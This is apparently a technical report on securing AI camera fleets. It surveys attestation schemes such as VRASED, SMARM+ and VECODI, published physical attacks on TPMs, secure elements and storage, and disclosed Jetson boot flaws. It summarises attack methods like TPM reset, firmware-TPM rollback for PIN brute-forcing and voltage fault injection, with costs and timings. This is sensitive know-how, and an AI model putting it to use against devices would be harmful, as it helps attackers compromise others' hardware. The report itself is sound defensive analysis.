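To detect changes made after loading, a device has to measure its memory while it runs, even though all its other software may be malicious. In *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018) proved that VRASED, a design for microcontrollers with a few kilobytes of memory, can do this. The camera's Jetson is far too large for VRASED, but a chip that turns a motorised camera mount might be small enough.

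The chip shares a secret key, K, with the verifier. When the verifier sends a random challenge, a program in read-only memory computes a keyed hash (HMAC) of the chip's memory:

response = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), memory contents)

The verifier repeats the calculation with the contents it expects and compares the results. Malware could try to cheat by reading K, by jumping into the middle of the attestation program, or by interrupting it and moving to a part of memory that it has already measured. VRASED therefore adds a small circuit that monitors seven of the processor's signals and resets the chip as soon as it detects a violation. One of its rules, in words, is:

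(instruction is outside the attestation program) AND (it reads from K's addresses) → reset

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues wrote ten such rules in formal logic. A model checker, which is a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, confirmed that the circuit obeys them all. The HMAC code came from a library that already had a proof of correctness. A theorem prover then derived two guarantees from the rules and the code:

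- If the program finishes, its response reflects the memory as it was when the program started.
- An attacker who controls all the other software has only a negligible chance of producing a valid response for memory contents that the chip did not have.

The work also exposed a mistake in an older design called SMART. A processor takes a short time to switch off interrupts, and malware could steal the key during that delay. SMART's designers had assumed that the switch-off was instant.

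The proof rests on seven assumptions. Five concern the processor, for example that the signal giving the current instruction's address is always right and that a reset clears every register. The other two concern the compiler, because no verified compiler existed for this kind of chip.

The proof does not cover physical attacks because they can make these assumptions false. A sudden voltage change may make a processor skip an instruction or corrupt a signal, putting the chip in a state the model checker never examined. Someone who extracts K with a probe can compute valid responses on a laptop. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues leave defense against such attacks to tamper-resistant hardware.

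VRASED's developers tested it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. It made the processor about 6% larger and took 0.45 seconds to measure four kilobytes at 8 MHz. A manufacturer can't add it to existing devices with a software update, because it requires a modified processor. Researchers have since extended the design to prove other things, including that a device has erased its memory, according to an abstract in the CPS-VO research archive.

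### Memory checks and real-time deadlines

An interrupt is a signal that makes a processor drop its current work for something urgent, such as a motor that needs a new command. VRASED resets the chip if an interrupt arrives during a measurement, so the software has to switch interrupts off first. Half a second without interrupts may not matter for a sensor that reports once a minute, but a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time.

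Allowing interrupts would let malware move around in memory and avoid the measurement. As a compromise, an earlier method called SMARM divides the memory into blocks, measures them in a secret random order, and allows interrupts between blocks. Malware can find out how many blocks the device has measured, but not which ones.

Suppose the malware fits into one of n blocks. If it stays there, the device is certain to measure it. Its best strategy is to move to a random block after each measurement. The next block measured will then contain the malware with probability 1/n, so its chance of escaping all n measurements is:

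(1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 1/e ≈ 37% when n is large

Seven complete passes reduce this to about 0.09%. If malware had infected 10,000 such devices, around nine would still pass.

*SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026) tested the method on an STM32 Nucleo-144 board with a 110 MHz processor. The board measured its memory while running a task 10, 100 or 1,000 times a second. With blocks of up to 1,024 bytes, the task ran at very close to its normal rate. With 2,048-byte blocks it ran at 55% to 75% of that rate, and with 4,096-byte blocks at about 30%.

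The board needed 490 milliseconds to measure 512 blocks of 1,024 bytes, or just under a millisecond each. A task that runs every millisecond can stay on schedule with blocks of that size, but not with blocks that take twice as long. More surprisingly, larger blocks also slowed the task that ran only ten times a second. The operating system's clock may have fallen behind, since it counts regular clock interrupts and would miss some while interrupts were off.

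Smaller blocks solve the timing problem but need more protected memory to store the secret order. This takes 576 bytes with 1,024-byte blocks and 13 kilobytes with 64-byte blocks. SMARM+ offers two ways to reduce it:

- The device keeps one bit per block to record whether it has measured that block, and picks each new block at random from the rest. With 1,024-byte blocks, this needs 64 bytes and takes 7% longer.
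- The device works out the order as it goes by encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. This needs only 16 bytes but takes 48% longer.

All these times are for a single pass. Seven passes would take at least three and a half seconds, plus the time the other tasks use in between.

### Attesting a single inference

Even if the vision program is intact in memory, an alert may not have come from it. Malware could leave the program unchanged and send the authority a fake alert. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) addresses this by extending VRASED so that the device can produce a proof of execution, which is evidence that a given piece of code ran successfully and produced a given output.

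Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, applied the idea to AI. They used a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board, also with a 110 MHz processor, and a 76-kilobyte image classifier. An inference works like this:

1. A user sends a signed request containing a counter, which must be higher than in the previous request.
2. Code in the TEE checks the signature, the counter and the number of inferences that the model's owner has allowed.
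3. The TEE switches off interrupts and starts the inference program, which it has kept locked away from the ordinary software.
4. The program reads the sensor and runs the model.
5. The TEE locks the program's memory again and signs the output, together with the counter and the identities of the program and the model.

The limit in the second step makes it harder to steal the model by querying it thousands of times and training a copy on the outputs. The verifier never needs to see the image, so the owner can keep the footage private.

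Protecting the program added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference that took 1.16 seconds. Signing the result took another 230 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues suggest processing several images under one signature, which would reduce the signing time to 23 milliseconds per image for a batch of ten. Interrupts stay off for the whole inference, which is a bigger problem for a moving machine. The team proposes an extension that would allow interrupts but has not built it.

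The inference library stays outside the TEE, which reduces the code that must be trusted from 34,865 lines to 1,523. Kiri and colleagues assume that this code has no flaws. They ran one test for each type of attack they expected, such as replaying an old request, and the board blocked every attack. These tests are a useful check of the design, but a much weaker one than having outsiders try to break it.

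The signature covers the code that reads the sensor but not what is in front of the lens, so it would not reveal a printed picture taped over the camera.

A camera with an ordinary TPM can tie an output to a measured boot state, but this is weaker because it doesn't show that the model produced the output. In Sokolov's experiment, the TPM's quote included a hash of the output, so nobody could attach a different output to that quote afterwards. But malware that can request quotes could supply a false output before the quote is made.

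### Attesting a group of devices

*ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) arranges devices in a tree so that a server can check many of them through one combined report. Each device computes a short authentication code from its firmware's hash, combines it with the codes from the devices below it, and passes the result up the tree. The server computes the code it expects for the whole group and compares it with the one it receives.

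Attestation took 529 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer, with a separate TPM. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the TPM. Hsu and colleagues then simulated a tree of 100,000 devices, using the Raspberry Pi's timings for each one. Attesting the whole tree took 3.2 seconds when each device had two others below it, and 1.7 seconds when it had eight. These totals may be optimistic, because they also report 5.3 seconds for a single path only five layers deep, which is hard to reconcile with 3.2 seconds for a two-way tree of about 17 layers.

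If the combined code is wrong, the server can't easily identify which device caused the failure. It could repeatedly split the group in half and test each part, but finding one bad camera among 10,000 this way would take about 14 more rounds. A camera that loses power may also cut off the ones below it, since each device forwards requests to the next.

The road authority might gain little from this arrangement. Each camera has its own mobile connection, so the server can challenge them all at once and let them do the slow TPM work in parallel. A group report makes more sense for devices that already communicate through one another, such as sensors in a factory.

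Hsu and colleagues recommend a full check every 30 to 60 minutes. In between, each device reads its own PCRs every few seconds and reports any change. They present this as a defence against the time-of-check to time-of-use problem, but it works only if something on the device measures new code as it arrives, as IMA does. Malware that alters a running program directly in memory leaves the PCRs unchanged.

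### From one board to 10,000 cameras

| Work | Hardware tested | Time | Memory | Attacker assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRASED | Modified microcontroller on an FPGA | 0.45 s for 4 KB | 4.5 KB of read-only memory, 2.3 KB of RAM | Controls all software outside read-only memory |
| Baciu and colleagues | STM32H573I-DK | 27.8 ms or more | 360 KB of flash and 140 KB of RAM for the secure firmware | Intercepts or alters messages |
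| VECODI | NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q | 0.83 ms per inference, plus 230 ms to sign | 39 KB of RAM for the decrypted part of the model | Controls software outside the TEE and can copy the flash memory |
| SMARM+ | STM32 Nucleo-144 | 526 or 726 ms per pass with 1,024-byte blocks | 64 or 16 bytes of protected memory | Controls software outside the TEE |
| ESAU | Raspberry Pi 4 with a TPM | 529 ms per device | Not reported | Takes over device software remotely, or runs the cloud service and is curious |

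None of these designs is claimed to stop an attacker who disturbs the chip's voltage or probes its circuits, though anyone who takes a camera off its pole can try both.

The prototypes' hardware also differs greatly from the fleet's. Four of the five ran on microcontrollers, and even the fifth, a Raspberry Pi, did not run an AI model in its test. A Jetson has gigabytes of memory, a graphics processor and a full Linux system. Much of its memory changes as programs run, so the verifier would have no fixed hash to compare it with. Measuring only the program code and the model would avoid that problem, but the timings from these small boards do not show how long this would take on a Jetson or how much it would delay the vision program.

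Setting up thousands of devices introduces errors that a single prototype avoids. Kiri and colleagues installed the software and keys on their board by hand and left this step out of their measurements. A company making 10,000 cameras would have to repeat it for each one. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon cite studies in which poor configuration or key storage undermined the type of TEE they used, despite its hardware protections. A proof that assumes a correctly configured chip would not reveal such mistakes.

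None of these studies measured how often a device that nobody has tampered with fails attestation over months of power cuts, interrupted updates and poor mobile coverage. If one in every 10,000 checks failed this way, an authority checking 10,000 cameras every hour would get an average of 24 false alarms a day. If it withheld the model's key each time, it would disable working cameras.

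## Laboratory attacks on the chips that hold the keys

Remote attestation depends on two assumptions about the TPM, that its registers return to zero only when the whole machine restarts and that its private keys never leave it. Researchers have broken both on commercially available products. Most of them attacked laptops and desktop computers rather than cameras, but edge devices use the same kinds of TPM, flash memory and secure element.

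### Resetting a discrete TPM

A discrete TPM has its own power supply and reset line. Someone who can reach the circuit board may therefore be able to restart the TPM alone, which clears its PCRs while the computer keeps running.

Bernhard Kauer discovered this weakness in an early TPM in 2004. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) showed that attackers can still exploit it on the current version, TPM 2.0. They attacked a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with a recent ASRock motherboard, both with an Infineon TPM. Both computers ran Windows 11 with BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, in its default setting, which seals the disk key to the boot state and asks for no PIN.

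The researchers started each computer from their own copy of Linux, reset the TPM, and gave it the measurements that a normal Windows start would have produced. Those measurements are not secret, since they come from event logs and published certificates. The PCRs then held the expected values, so the TPM released the disk key. On both computers, they could read and change every file after less than ten minutes of physical access, using cables that cost at most $5.

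The attack does not extract the TPM's private keys, and an attacker has to repeat it on every computer. It threatens remote attestation as well as sealing, as Kauer had already pointed out. Suppose camera 4,217 had a discrete TPM. An attacker who could run altered software on the camera, reset the TPM and replay the approved measurements would get a genuine quote with a fresh random number that would pass all five of the verifier's checks.

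However, the attacker must be able to start their own operating system. An ordinary PC accepts several signed versions of Linux, but a camera maker can configure secure boot to accept only its own software. The attacker would then need to find a flaw in that software. Some circuit boards may also link the TPM's reset to the processor's, so that neither can restart alone. Two computers are too few to show how common such boards are.

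Werling and colleagues considered and rejected several other defences. A start-up password doesn't help much because an attacker with access to the board can often clear it. Encrypting the traffic between the TPM and the processor fails because the attacker's own software can open a valid encrypted session. Hiding the PCR values and event log would slow the attacker, but verifiers need the log to find out why a check failed. The paper reports no response from Infineon or the computer makers.

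### Listening on the TPM's bus

An attacker can also record the signals on the bus, the wires between the TPM and the processor, without tampering with the TPM itself. If the TPM sends a sealed key across the bus unencrypted, the attacker can read it. Werling and colleagues price the equipment at $1,499 for a professional logic analyser, $97 for a board with a reconfigurable chip, or about $10 for a small microcontroller.

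The reported saving of 98.5% or more from the reset attack applies only in comparison with the professional analyser. Compared with the $10 microcontroller, the $5 of cable used in the reset attack saves only half. The difference in skill probably matters more. Listening to the bus requires attaching probes to every line without damaging it, while the reset attack requires finding only one power or reset line.

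The Trusted Computing Group takes the opposite view, that passive attacks such as listening usually need less effort than active ones. It may be right about cameras. Strict secure boot doesn't stop an attacker who listens to the bus, because the attacker doesn't need to start a different operating system. The camera starts its approved software, the TPM releases the model's key as usual, and the attacker records it. Encrypting the bus traffic prevents this. A camera with a discrete TPM therefore needs both encrypted bus traffic and strict secure boot, since each addresses only one of the two attacks.

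### Rolling back a firmware TPM

Firmware TPMs have no exposed bus to probe, but those in AMD and Intel computers lack permanent memory of their own. The processor therefore encrypts the TPM's state and stores it in a separate flash chip on the circuit board. An attacker cannot read or edit the encrypted copy, but may be able to save it and put it back later.

Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, presented at the ACM CCS security conference in November, used such a rollback to guess PINs. Windows normally sets the TPM to allow 32 wrong PINs and then one more attempt every ten minutes. Trying every four-digit PIN would take:

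10,000 PINs × 10 minutes ≈ 69 days

The team restored the old state at each restart, which also restored the old count of wrong PINs. Their equipment could then make 4.14 attempts a minute at the Windows login screen:

10,000 PINs ÷ 4.14 per minute ≈ 40 hours

The longest time needed to guess the six-digit PIN that BitLocker can request at start-up fell from 19 years to 20 days. The search runs about eight times faster than at the login screen because BitLocker allows 32 attempts per restart and the login screen allows only five.

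Manufacturers had foreseen rollback. Some newer flash chips contain a counter that is only supposed to go up, and the processor rejects a stored state that doesn't match it. The flash chip signs its counter readings with a key that it shares with the processor. Werling and colleagues tested nine computers made between 2015 and 2025 and found three weaknesses:

- Two AMD desktops had no such flash chip, and writing back an old copy of the state was enough.
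- AMD's processors tell the flash chip to increase the counter but don't check that it has done so. A small circuit placed between the two can block the instruction and report success.
- Flash chips from Winbond, which has over a quarter of the market for this type of memory, leak the signing key if their supply voltage drops briefly at the right moment. The attacker can then sign any counter value.

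The simple method of writing back an old copy failed on all five Intel computers, but an attack using the third weakness succeeded on one of them, a Framework laptop with a Winbond chip.

The team demonstrated complete attacks on two laptops. On an AMD-based HP, they found a four-digit login PIN in 57 minutes, not counting a 22-minute interruption to fix their script. On the Framework, they found a six-digit start-up PIN in just under seven minutes. Both searches started close to the right answer and needed only 236 guesses. The 40-hour and 20-day figures are therefore calculated from measured speeds, and no one has run a search of that length.

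The microcontroller at the centre of the equipment costs about $5, but the attack also needs a custom circuit board, a device that reads the screen and types, and someone who can remove the flash chip without damaging it. The paper gives no total cost. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* estimates that an attacker needs the computer on a bench for hours to weeks. Each successful attack unlocks one computer, but the team has published its designs and software, so the next attacker has much less to work out.

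For a roadside camera, the count of wrong PINs hardly matters because nobody enters one. Rollback would matter more if the camera's TPM stored a value such as the oldest firmware version the camera may accept. An attacker could then restore an earlier value and install firmware with a known flaw. Rollback does not reveal the TPM's private keys or forge PCR values, which the TPM rebuilds at every start. The team tested only PC processors, so the Jetson's Arm processor may behave differently.

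The team also found that the counters on chips from all three manufacturers tested return to zero after about 4.3 billion increases. If a device used such a counter to block old firmware, the return to zero would make every old version valid again. The team reached that point in four to six weeks. Macronix, one of the manufacturers, calculated that it would take 680 years and closed the report as impractical. That calculation was based on a normal pace of updates, but an attacker with the chip's key could send them continuously.

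### How the makers responded

When *Hello Again* came out, none of the companies had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft had rated the login attack moderate and promised only to raise its recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six, which would increase the worst-case attack time from 40 hours to 168 days.

AMD published a security bulletin a few days later. According to unwire.hk's *BitLocker PIN 防護被破 6 位數暴力破解時間 由 19 年縮至 20 天* (2026), AMD scored the missing counter check at 5.1 out of 10 and scheduled firmware fixes between November 2026 and February 2027. Owners get these fixes only when their computer's maker issues its own update. Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* reports that makers are slow to issue such updates and reluctant to do so for hardware more than a few years old. A road authority that keeps cameras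 on poles for ten years could face the same problem.

Intel replied that the research had not demonstrated a vulnerability in any Intel component. That is accurate, since the leak was in Winbond's chip, but Intel's firmware made the leak worse by sending the flash chip the same starting value at every boot, so a key leaked once keeps working. Winbond first heard about the voltage problem in January 2025. It is considering a redesigned chip but has given no date. A firmware update cannot repair the chips already sold.

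The replay protection also makes repairs harder. When the Framework's flash chip failed during the research, the team could not fit a new one, because the processor would accept only the old chip's key. Framework told them it would have to replace the whole main board.

### Extracting everything from a firmware TPM

*faulTPM* (2023), an earlier paper by Jacob, Werling and colleagues in the same Berlin group, describes an attack that went further than rollback. The researchers disturbed the voltage of the AMD security processor that runs the firmware TPM and extracted a secret unique to that chip. With this secret, they could decrypt the TPM's entire stored state, including its private keys. Someone who did this to camera 4,217 could impersonate it from a laptop, without keeping the camera running.

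Sims reports in *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* that the attack costs about $200 and takes hours of physical access on AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 processors. The older Zen 1 and Zen+ processors have a flaw in their read-only memory that AMD cannot patch, and an attacker needs only an ordinary flash programmer to compromise them.

The attack also affects disks protected by both a TPM and a PIN. BitLocker mixes the PIN into the disk's encryption, so a long PIN still protects the data after an attacker has broken the TPM. A simpler design that relies on the TPM to check the PIN would lose all its protection.

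### A flaw in certified secure elements

Secure elements undergo the strictest evaluations in the Common Criteria scheme, and Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, notes that people often consider them inviolable. He found a flaw in the code that Infineon's chips use to create signatures with ECDSA, a common signature method. An ECDSA signature contains a number s, calculated as:

s = k⁻¹ × (h + r × d) mod n

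Here d is the private key, h is the hash of the message, r is another part of the signature, and n is a public constant. The chip picks a new secret number k for each signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to calculate d. On the Infineon chips, the time taken to compute k⁻¹ depended on secret values, and an attacker could measure that time from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

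Roche worked out the flaw on a similar chip that he could program himself, then extracted a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people use to log in to websites. His equipment cost €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. The attacker also needs the device in hand. The security company NCC Group worked on duplicating the attack on request in late 2024, according to Kondziela (2025) in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

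A successful attack normally yields the keys of one device, and its wider effect depends on what that device does. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists older versions of the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, as affected along with YubiKeys. If the road authority signed its firmware with an ECDSA key in an affected unit, an insider who took the unit to a laboratory could endanger all 10,000 cameras.

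Yubico, which makes both products, has newer firmware without the flaw (version 5.7.0 for the YubiKey 5 and 2.4.0 for the YubiHSM 2), but Candid.Technology calls the vulnerability unfixable. The underlying library is Infineon's, and Roche's slides on *EUCLEAK* include Infineon's OPTIGA TPM in their impact analysis.

The flaw also raises doubts about certification. In Schneier on Security's *yubikey side channel attack* (2024), a reader quotes Roche's estimate that the flaw went unnoticed for over 14 years, through about 80 evaluations. The evaluators had tested the TPMs at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level.

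### Overwriting protected storage

Many embedded devices keep their most important settings in a replay-protected memory block, a small area of the main storage chip. Anyone can read it, but the chip accepts new data only with an authentication code made with a secret key. The block typically holds settings such as the oldest software version the device may run and whether its bootloader is locked.

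In *Keyless Entry* (2024, since updated), Fukami and Buurke attacked this area on Samsung storage chips. They made the chip accept a wrong authentication code by sending an electromagnetic pulse into it during the check. One of their three chip models stopped working during preparation, but the attack succeeded on the other two. Once they had found the right settings, they needed fewer than ten attempts on a new chip of either model. The equipment cost less than $7,000.

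The attack lets someone write any data to the storage without learning the secret key. A thief could set a camera's minimum software version back to last year's, then install validly signed firmware with a known flaw. Fukami and Buurke warn that some car computers rely on this kind of storage for secure boot. However, they tested chips in a socket and did not take over a complete device. Samsung investigated and registered the flaw as CVE-2024-31955.

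### The data-centre comparison

Attackers can also tap the wires between a server's processor and its main memory. In *TEE.fail* (October 2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that records this traffic. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at $170,000. The processor encrypts the data, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. By matching these repeated results, the team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server.

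The researchers could use that one key to sign false attestation reports for any number of machines. They also made AI work on an unprotected computer appear to be running inside NVIDIA's protected environment. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope, and Intel has said that it cannot fix the memory encryption with an update. Users are advised to accept only machines known to be in secure buildings, a condition that a roadside camera cannot meet.

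| Attack | Equipment cost | Time with the device | What the attacker gets | Reach of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM reset | $0–5 | Under 10 minutes | Sealed keys; potentially false quotes | One device |
| Bus listening | About $10–1,499 | Not reported | Keys sent unencrypted | One device |
| Firmware TPM rollback | $5 for the controller, plus other parts | Hours to weeks | Unlimited PIN guesses; old stored state | One device |
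| faulTPM | About $200 | Hours | All of the TPM's secrets | One device |
| EUCLEAK | About €11,000 | Not reported | A private signing key | One device, or a fleet if the key signs its firmware |
| Protected storage | Under $7,000 | Fewer than 10 tries after preparation | Control of protected settings | One device |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Not reported | A server's attestation key | Any machine, unless the verifier lists approved processors |

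For the first six attacks, "one device" applies to secrets that differ between devices, not to the vision model that all 10,000 cameras share.

### Should the TPM be inside the processor?

The Trusted Computing Group and the certification bodies value discrete TPMs because manufacturers design them to resist tampering and evaluators test that resistance. *Not Discrete Enough* argues for putting the TPM inside the processor instead, on the grounds that a $5 attack can bypass a discrete chip's defences and that an integrated TPM gives attackers fewer openings.

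The November result weakens this argument. A discrete TPM keeps its state in its own memory, so nobody can roll it back by rewriting a neighbouring flash chip. *Hello Again* acknowledges that keeping the rollback counter in external flash brings back the exposed bus that firmware TPMs had removed. Putting the TPM inside the processor therefore isn't enough if the TPM still depends on an external chip.

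Microsoft's Pluton, a security processor built into some PC chips, seems to have the same problem. The Berlin team saw Pluton use the flash counter without checking for an increase, and expects the attack to work on it but has not demonstrated this. The Intel computers without replay-protected flash did better, apparently because they use Intel's own counter. The team recommends that Intel return to that method, but tested it against only the simplest rollback.

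The case for discrete chips has weaknesses too. Evaluators mainly test whether an attacker can extract secrets from the chip, but the reset attack feeds false measurements into it. A TPM can therefore meet the requirements for its certificate and still release a disk key to an attacker. EUCLEAK weakens the case more because it extracts a secret from the chip, which is the kind of attack evaluators were supposed to test for.

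Even so, extracting a private key cost about €11,000 in equipment for the certified Infineon chip and $200 for AMD's firmware TPM. These are only two products, but the difference is large. Firmware TPMs may also be easier to attack through software, because they share a processor with other code. TechSpot's *AMD TPM implementation includes two high severity flaws* describes one such case from 2026, where AMD's TPM contained a bug from the Trusted Computing Group's sample code. The bug could let someone with high privileges on the computer read sensitive data from the TPM firmware.

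On this evidence, a certified discrete chip is the better place for a camera's identity key, while a TPM inside the processor better ensures that boot measurements are genuine. A buyer choosing between them should ask the maker of a discrete design whether the TPM can restart without the processor, and should ask the maker of a firmware design where the TPM stores its state and what prevents that state from being rolled back.

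### Why a PIN does not suit a camera

In both papers, the Berlin researchers recommend a start-up PIN. It works well against the reset attack because the TPM then needs a secret that the attacker cannot reconstruct from the boot process. The PIN has to be longer to protect against rollback. An eight-digit BitLocker PIN would take up to about six years to guess at the speed they measured.

A camera that needs a PIN to start would stay offline after a power cut until someone came to enter it. If a power cut affected 500 cameras and a technician could visit ten a day, the last one would be offline for 50 working days. Storing the PIN in the camera would avoid the visits, but anyone who stole the camera would also get the PIN.

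The closest substitute is to have a server send a secret after each restart, which requires a network connection, as a server-held model key does. The secret can be long and random, so guessing it is impractical even if an attacker repeatedly rolls back the counter. But if the server relies only on remote attestation to decide whether to send the secret, an attacker who can forge the measurements by resetting the TPM will receive it.

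### From the laboratory to the roadside

How much a laboratory attack matters in the field depends largely on who carries it out. The first person to attack a chip may spend months finding the right place and moment to disturb it, whereas a follower starts from the published method. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, show how strongly this affects a risk rating under ISO/SAE 21434, the main cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. One method in the standard adds up points for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. A total of 25 or more means that an attack is hardly feasible, and 13 or less means that it is highly feasible. For an electromagnetic attack on a boot check, by someone who owns the device, they get:

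First attacker: 17 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 27 (very low feasibility)

Follower: 1 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 11 (high feasibility)

The device is equally well protected in both cases, but the follower needs much less time. If the follower has to secretly remove and refit a part in somebody else's vehicle, access scores 10 points and the total rises to 21, which means low feasibility. Two other methods in the standard rate the feasibility of every physical attack as very low, whatever the device. Breier and Hou consider this a mistake, because people resell, repair and dismantle vehicles, and an attacker can study a spare unit for as long as they like. Cameras are also resold, repaired and dismantled, so an attacker can study a spare one in the same way.

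Whether an attack is worthwhile also depends on the value of the secret. Spending ten minutes at each of 10,000 cameras would take almost 1,700 hours, not counting the time needed to travel to them and reach them, so collecting every camera's own key would make little sense. Stealing the model they share takes only one camera, which the thief can buy second-hand if that camera still holds the model's key or can obtain it. The thief can then work on the camera at home, unless it has an enclosure that detects the intrusion and erases the key first.

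Published attacks can also be a misleading guide to which weaknesses to fix first. Researchers rarely write about chips they failed to break, and a difficult attack on cryptography may attract more attention than an unlocked service port. Breier and Hou reviewed ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven got in through a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. They chose the ten themselves, so the proportions may not hold in general. But an attacker who can read a key through an open debug port doesn't need to disturb the chip's voltage. Before paying a laboratory to test its cameras against such attacks, the authority should check that the debug port on a production unit is locked and list every secret the cameras share.

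## Boot and attestation failures in products already sold

A device can fail without anyone disturbing its voltage or probing its wires, because makers ship bugs, leave test keys in place and let certificates expire, and criminals sometimes alter a device before its owner opens the box. The road authority should look first at the Jetson boards in its own cameras, because NVIDIA and outside researchers disclosed a series of flaws in the Jetson's software between February 2025 and November 2026.

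### Flaws in the Jetson's start-up software

CVE-2024-0148 is the public identifier for a flaw in how UEFI handles recovery mode, which technicians use to load software onto a board through a cable. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-0148* (2025), the flaw could let someone with physical access load untrusted code.

NVIDIA disclosed two more flaws in March 2026, both in the initrd, a small bundle of files that a Jetson uses for the last steps before its main operating system takes over. One of those steps unlocks the encrypted disk with a passphrase from a program inside the TEE. In CVE-2026-24153, described in stack.watch's *NVIDIA Jetson Linux initrd nvluks TApp Not Disabled Info Disclosure* (2026), the start-up software fails to disable that program, so someone with physical access and a basic user account may be able to obtain secret information. CVE-2026-24154 is more serious because someone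 with physical access and no account could interfere with the start-up commands and possibly run their own code.

The security company ONEKEY found a related flaw in May 2026. Kaiser explains in *Security Advisory* that a start-up script trusted a settings file that anyone with access to the disk could change. By changing the file, an attacker could take control of the board before the TEE program closed, and so recover the key to the encrypted disk. Secure boot did not prevent this, because the script was NVIDIA's own and validly signed.

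| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Affected releases | Fixed releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0148 | 7.6 | Jetson AGX Orin before 36.4.3; IGX Orin before 1.1 | 36.4.3; IGX 1.1 |
| CVE-2026-24153 | 5.2 | As for CVE-2026-24154 | As for CVE-2026-24154 |
| CVE-2026-24154 | 7.6 | Xavier, Orin and Thor boards: 35.x before 35.6.4, 36.x before 36.5, and 38.2 | 35.6.4; 36.5 |
| ONEKEY's flaw | 7.0, on a newer scale | 35.6.4, 36.5.0, 38.2.0, 38.2.1, 38.4.0 and 39.2.0 | 35.6.5; 36.5.2; 39.2.1 |

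The affected versions for CVE-2026-24154 come from NIST. ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, gives a single list of affected versions for both March flaws. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (2026) gives that flaw the lower score of 5.2 because it can reveal data but not change it.

Releases 35.6.4 and 36.5, which fixed the March flaws, both contained the flaw that ONEKEY found. An authority that had updated all its cameras in the spring would have had to update them again in the autumn.

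An operator might also have learned late that it needed to update. ONEKEY reported the flaw on 20 May, and NVIDIA had reproduced it by 17 June. In August NVIDIA said it had a fix and would tell its partners before the public, but declined to show ONEKEY the private notice. ONEKEY published its own advisory on 3 September, 106 days after its report. The 38.x releases, which run on Thor modules, still had no fix then. Kaiser advised owners who could not update to block access to the start-up menu with a password, and to burn their own key and the SecurityMode fuse. An operator who read only NVIDIA's page for release 36.5.2 would have learned that it contained "fixes for known issues and security vulnerabilities", with a pointer to the release notes for details.

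### How physical access lowers a severity score

The scores in the table can mislead the owner of a roadside camera. For flaws like CVE-2026-24154, the usual scoring system adds a number for the harm to a number for how easily an attacker can reach the flaw. It then multiplies the total by 1.08 and rounds up:

Physical access needed: 1.08 × (6.05 + 0.91) = 7.52, which rounds up to 7.6

Same flaw, reachable over a network: 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.89) = 10.73, capped at 10

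The need for physical access therefore lowers the score by 2.4 points. This reduction makes more sense for a server in a locked room than for a camera on a pole. An authority that repairs only flaws scoring 9 or more would leave all four of these in place.

Severity scores for the flaw also differ. The database entry *CVE-2026-24154* gives 7.6, which assumes that the harm can spread beyond the flawed component. NIST's own analysis doesn't assume this, and its ratings work out to 6.8.

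### Whether attestation would have revealed them

Attestation is of limited use for detecting an attack through one of these flaws, because the flawed code still produces the approved hash.

With CVE-2024-0148, the untrusted code might produce an unfamiliar hash, but only if UEFI measures that code before running it. Whether it does is unclear from the public record. Exploiting CVE-2026-24153 produces no unusual measurement, since the attacker only requests a secret from a genuine program.

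An attacker using ONEKEY's flaw has to change a start-up setting, which may alter one of the PCRs. But the attacker can do this while the camera is offline and restore the setting before reconnecting it. Anyone who has the disk key can also replace the vision program or its weights without changing the boot measurements, which don't cover those files. IMA, which measures files after boot, might reveal the replacement if the authority had written a rule for it, but the attacker can delete that rule if it is on the same disk.

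Other flaws can be exploited without touching the camera. On 24 November 2026 NVIDIA disclosed ten more flaws in Jetson boards and the related IGX Thor, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026). The worst, CVE-2026-65135, scores 9.8. It is in a library that encodes and decodes video, and could let an attacker run code on the device. An outsider may have no way to exploit it on a camera that only encodes its own footage, but might on one that also decodes video from elsewhere. On either camera, boot measurements taken before the attack would still match.

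### A flaw that no update can repair

NVIDIA can replace the software that contains all of these flaws. In December 2025, however, a researcher presented an unrepairable flaw in an older processor, the Tegra X2. Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* places the flaw in the boot ROM, the permanent code that runs first. Red Hot Cyber confirms that this code is part of the silicon and a software update can't change it.

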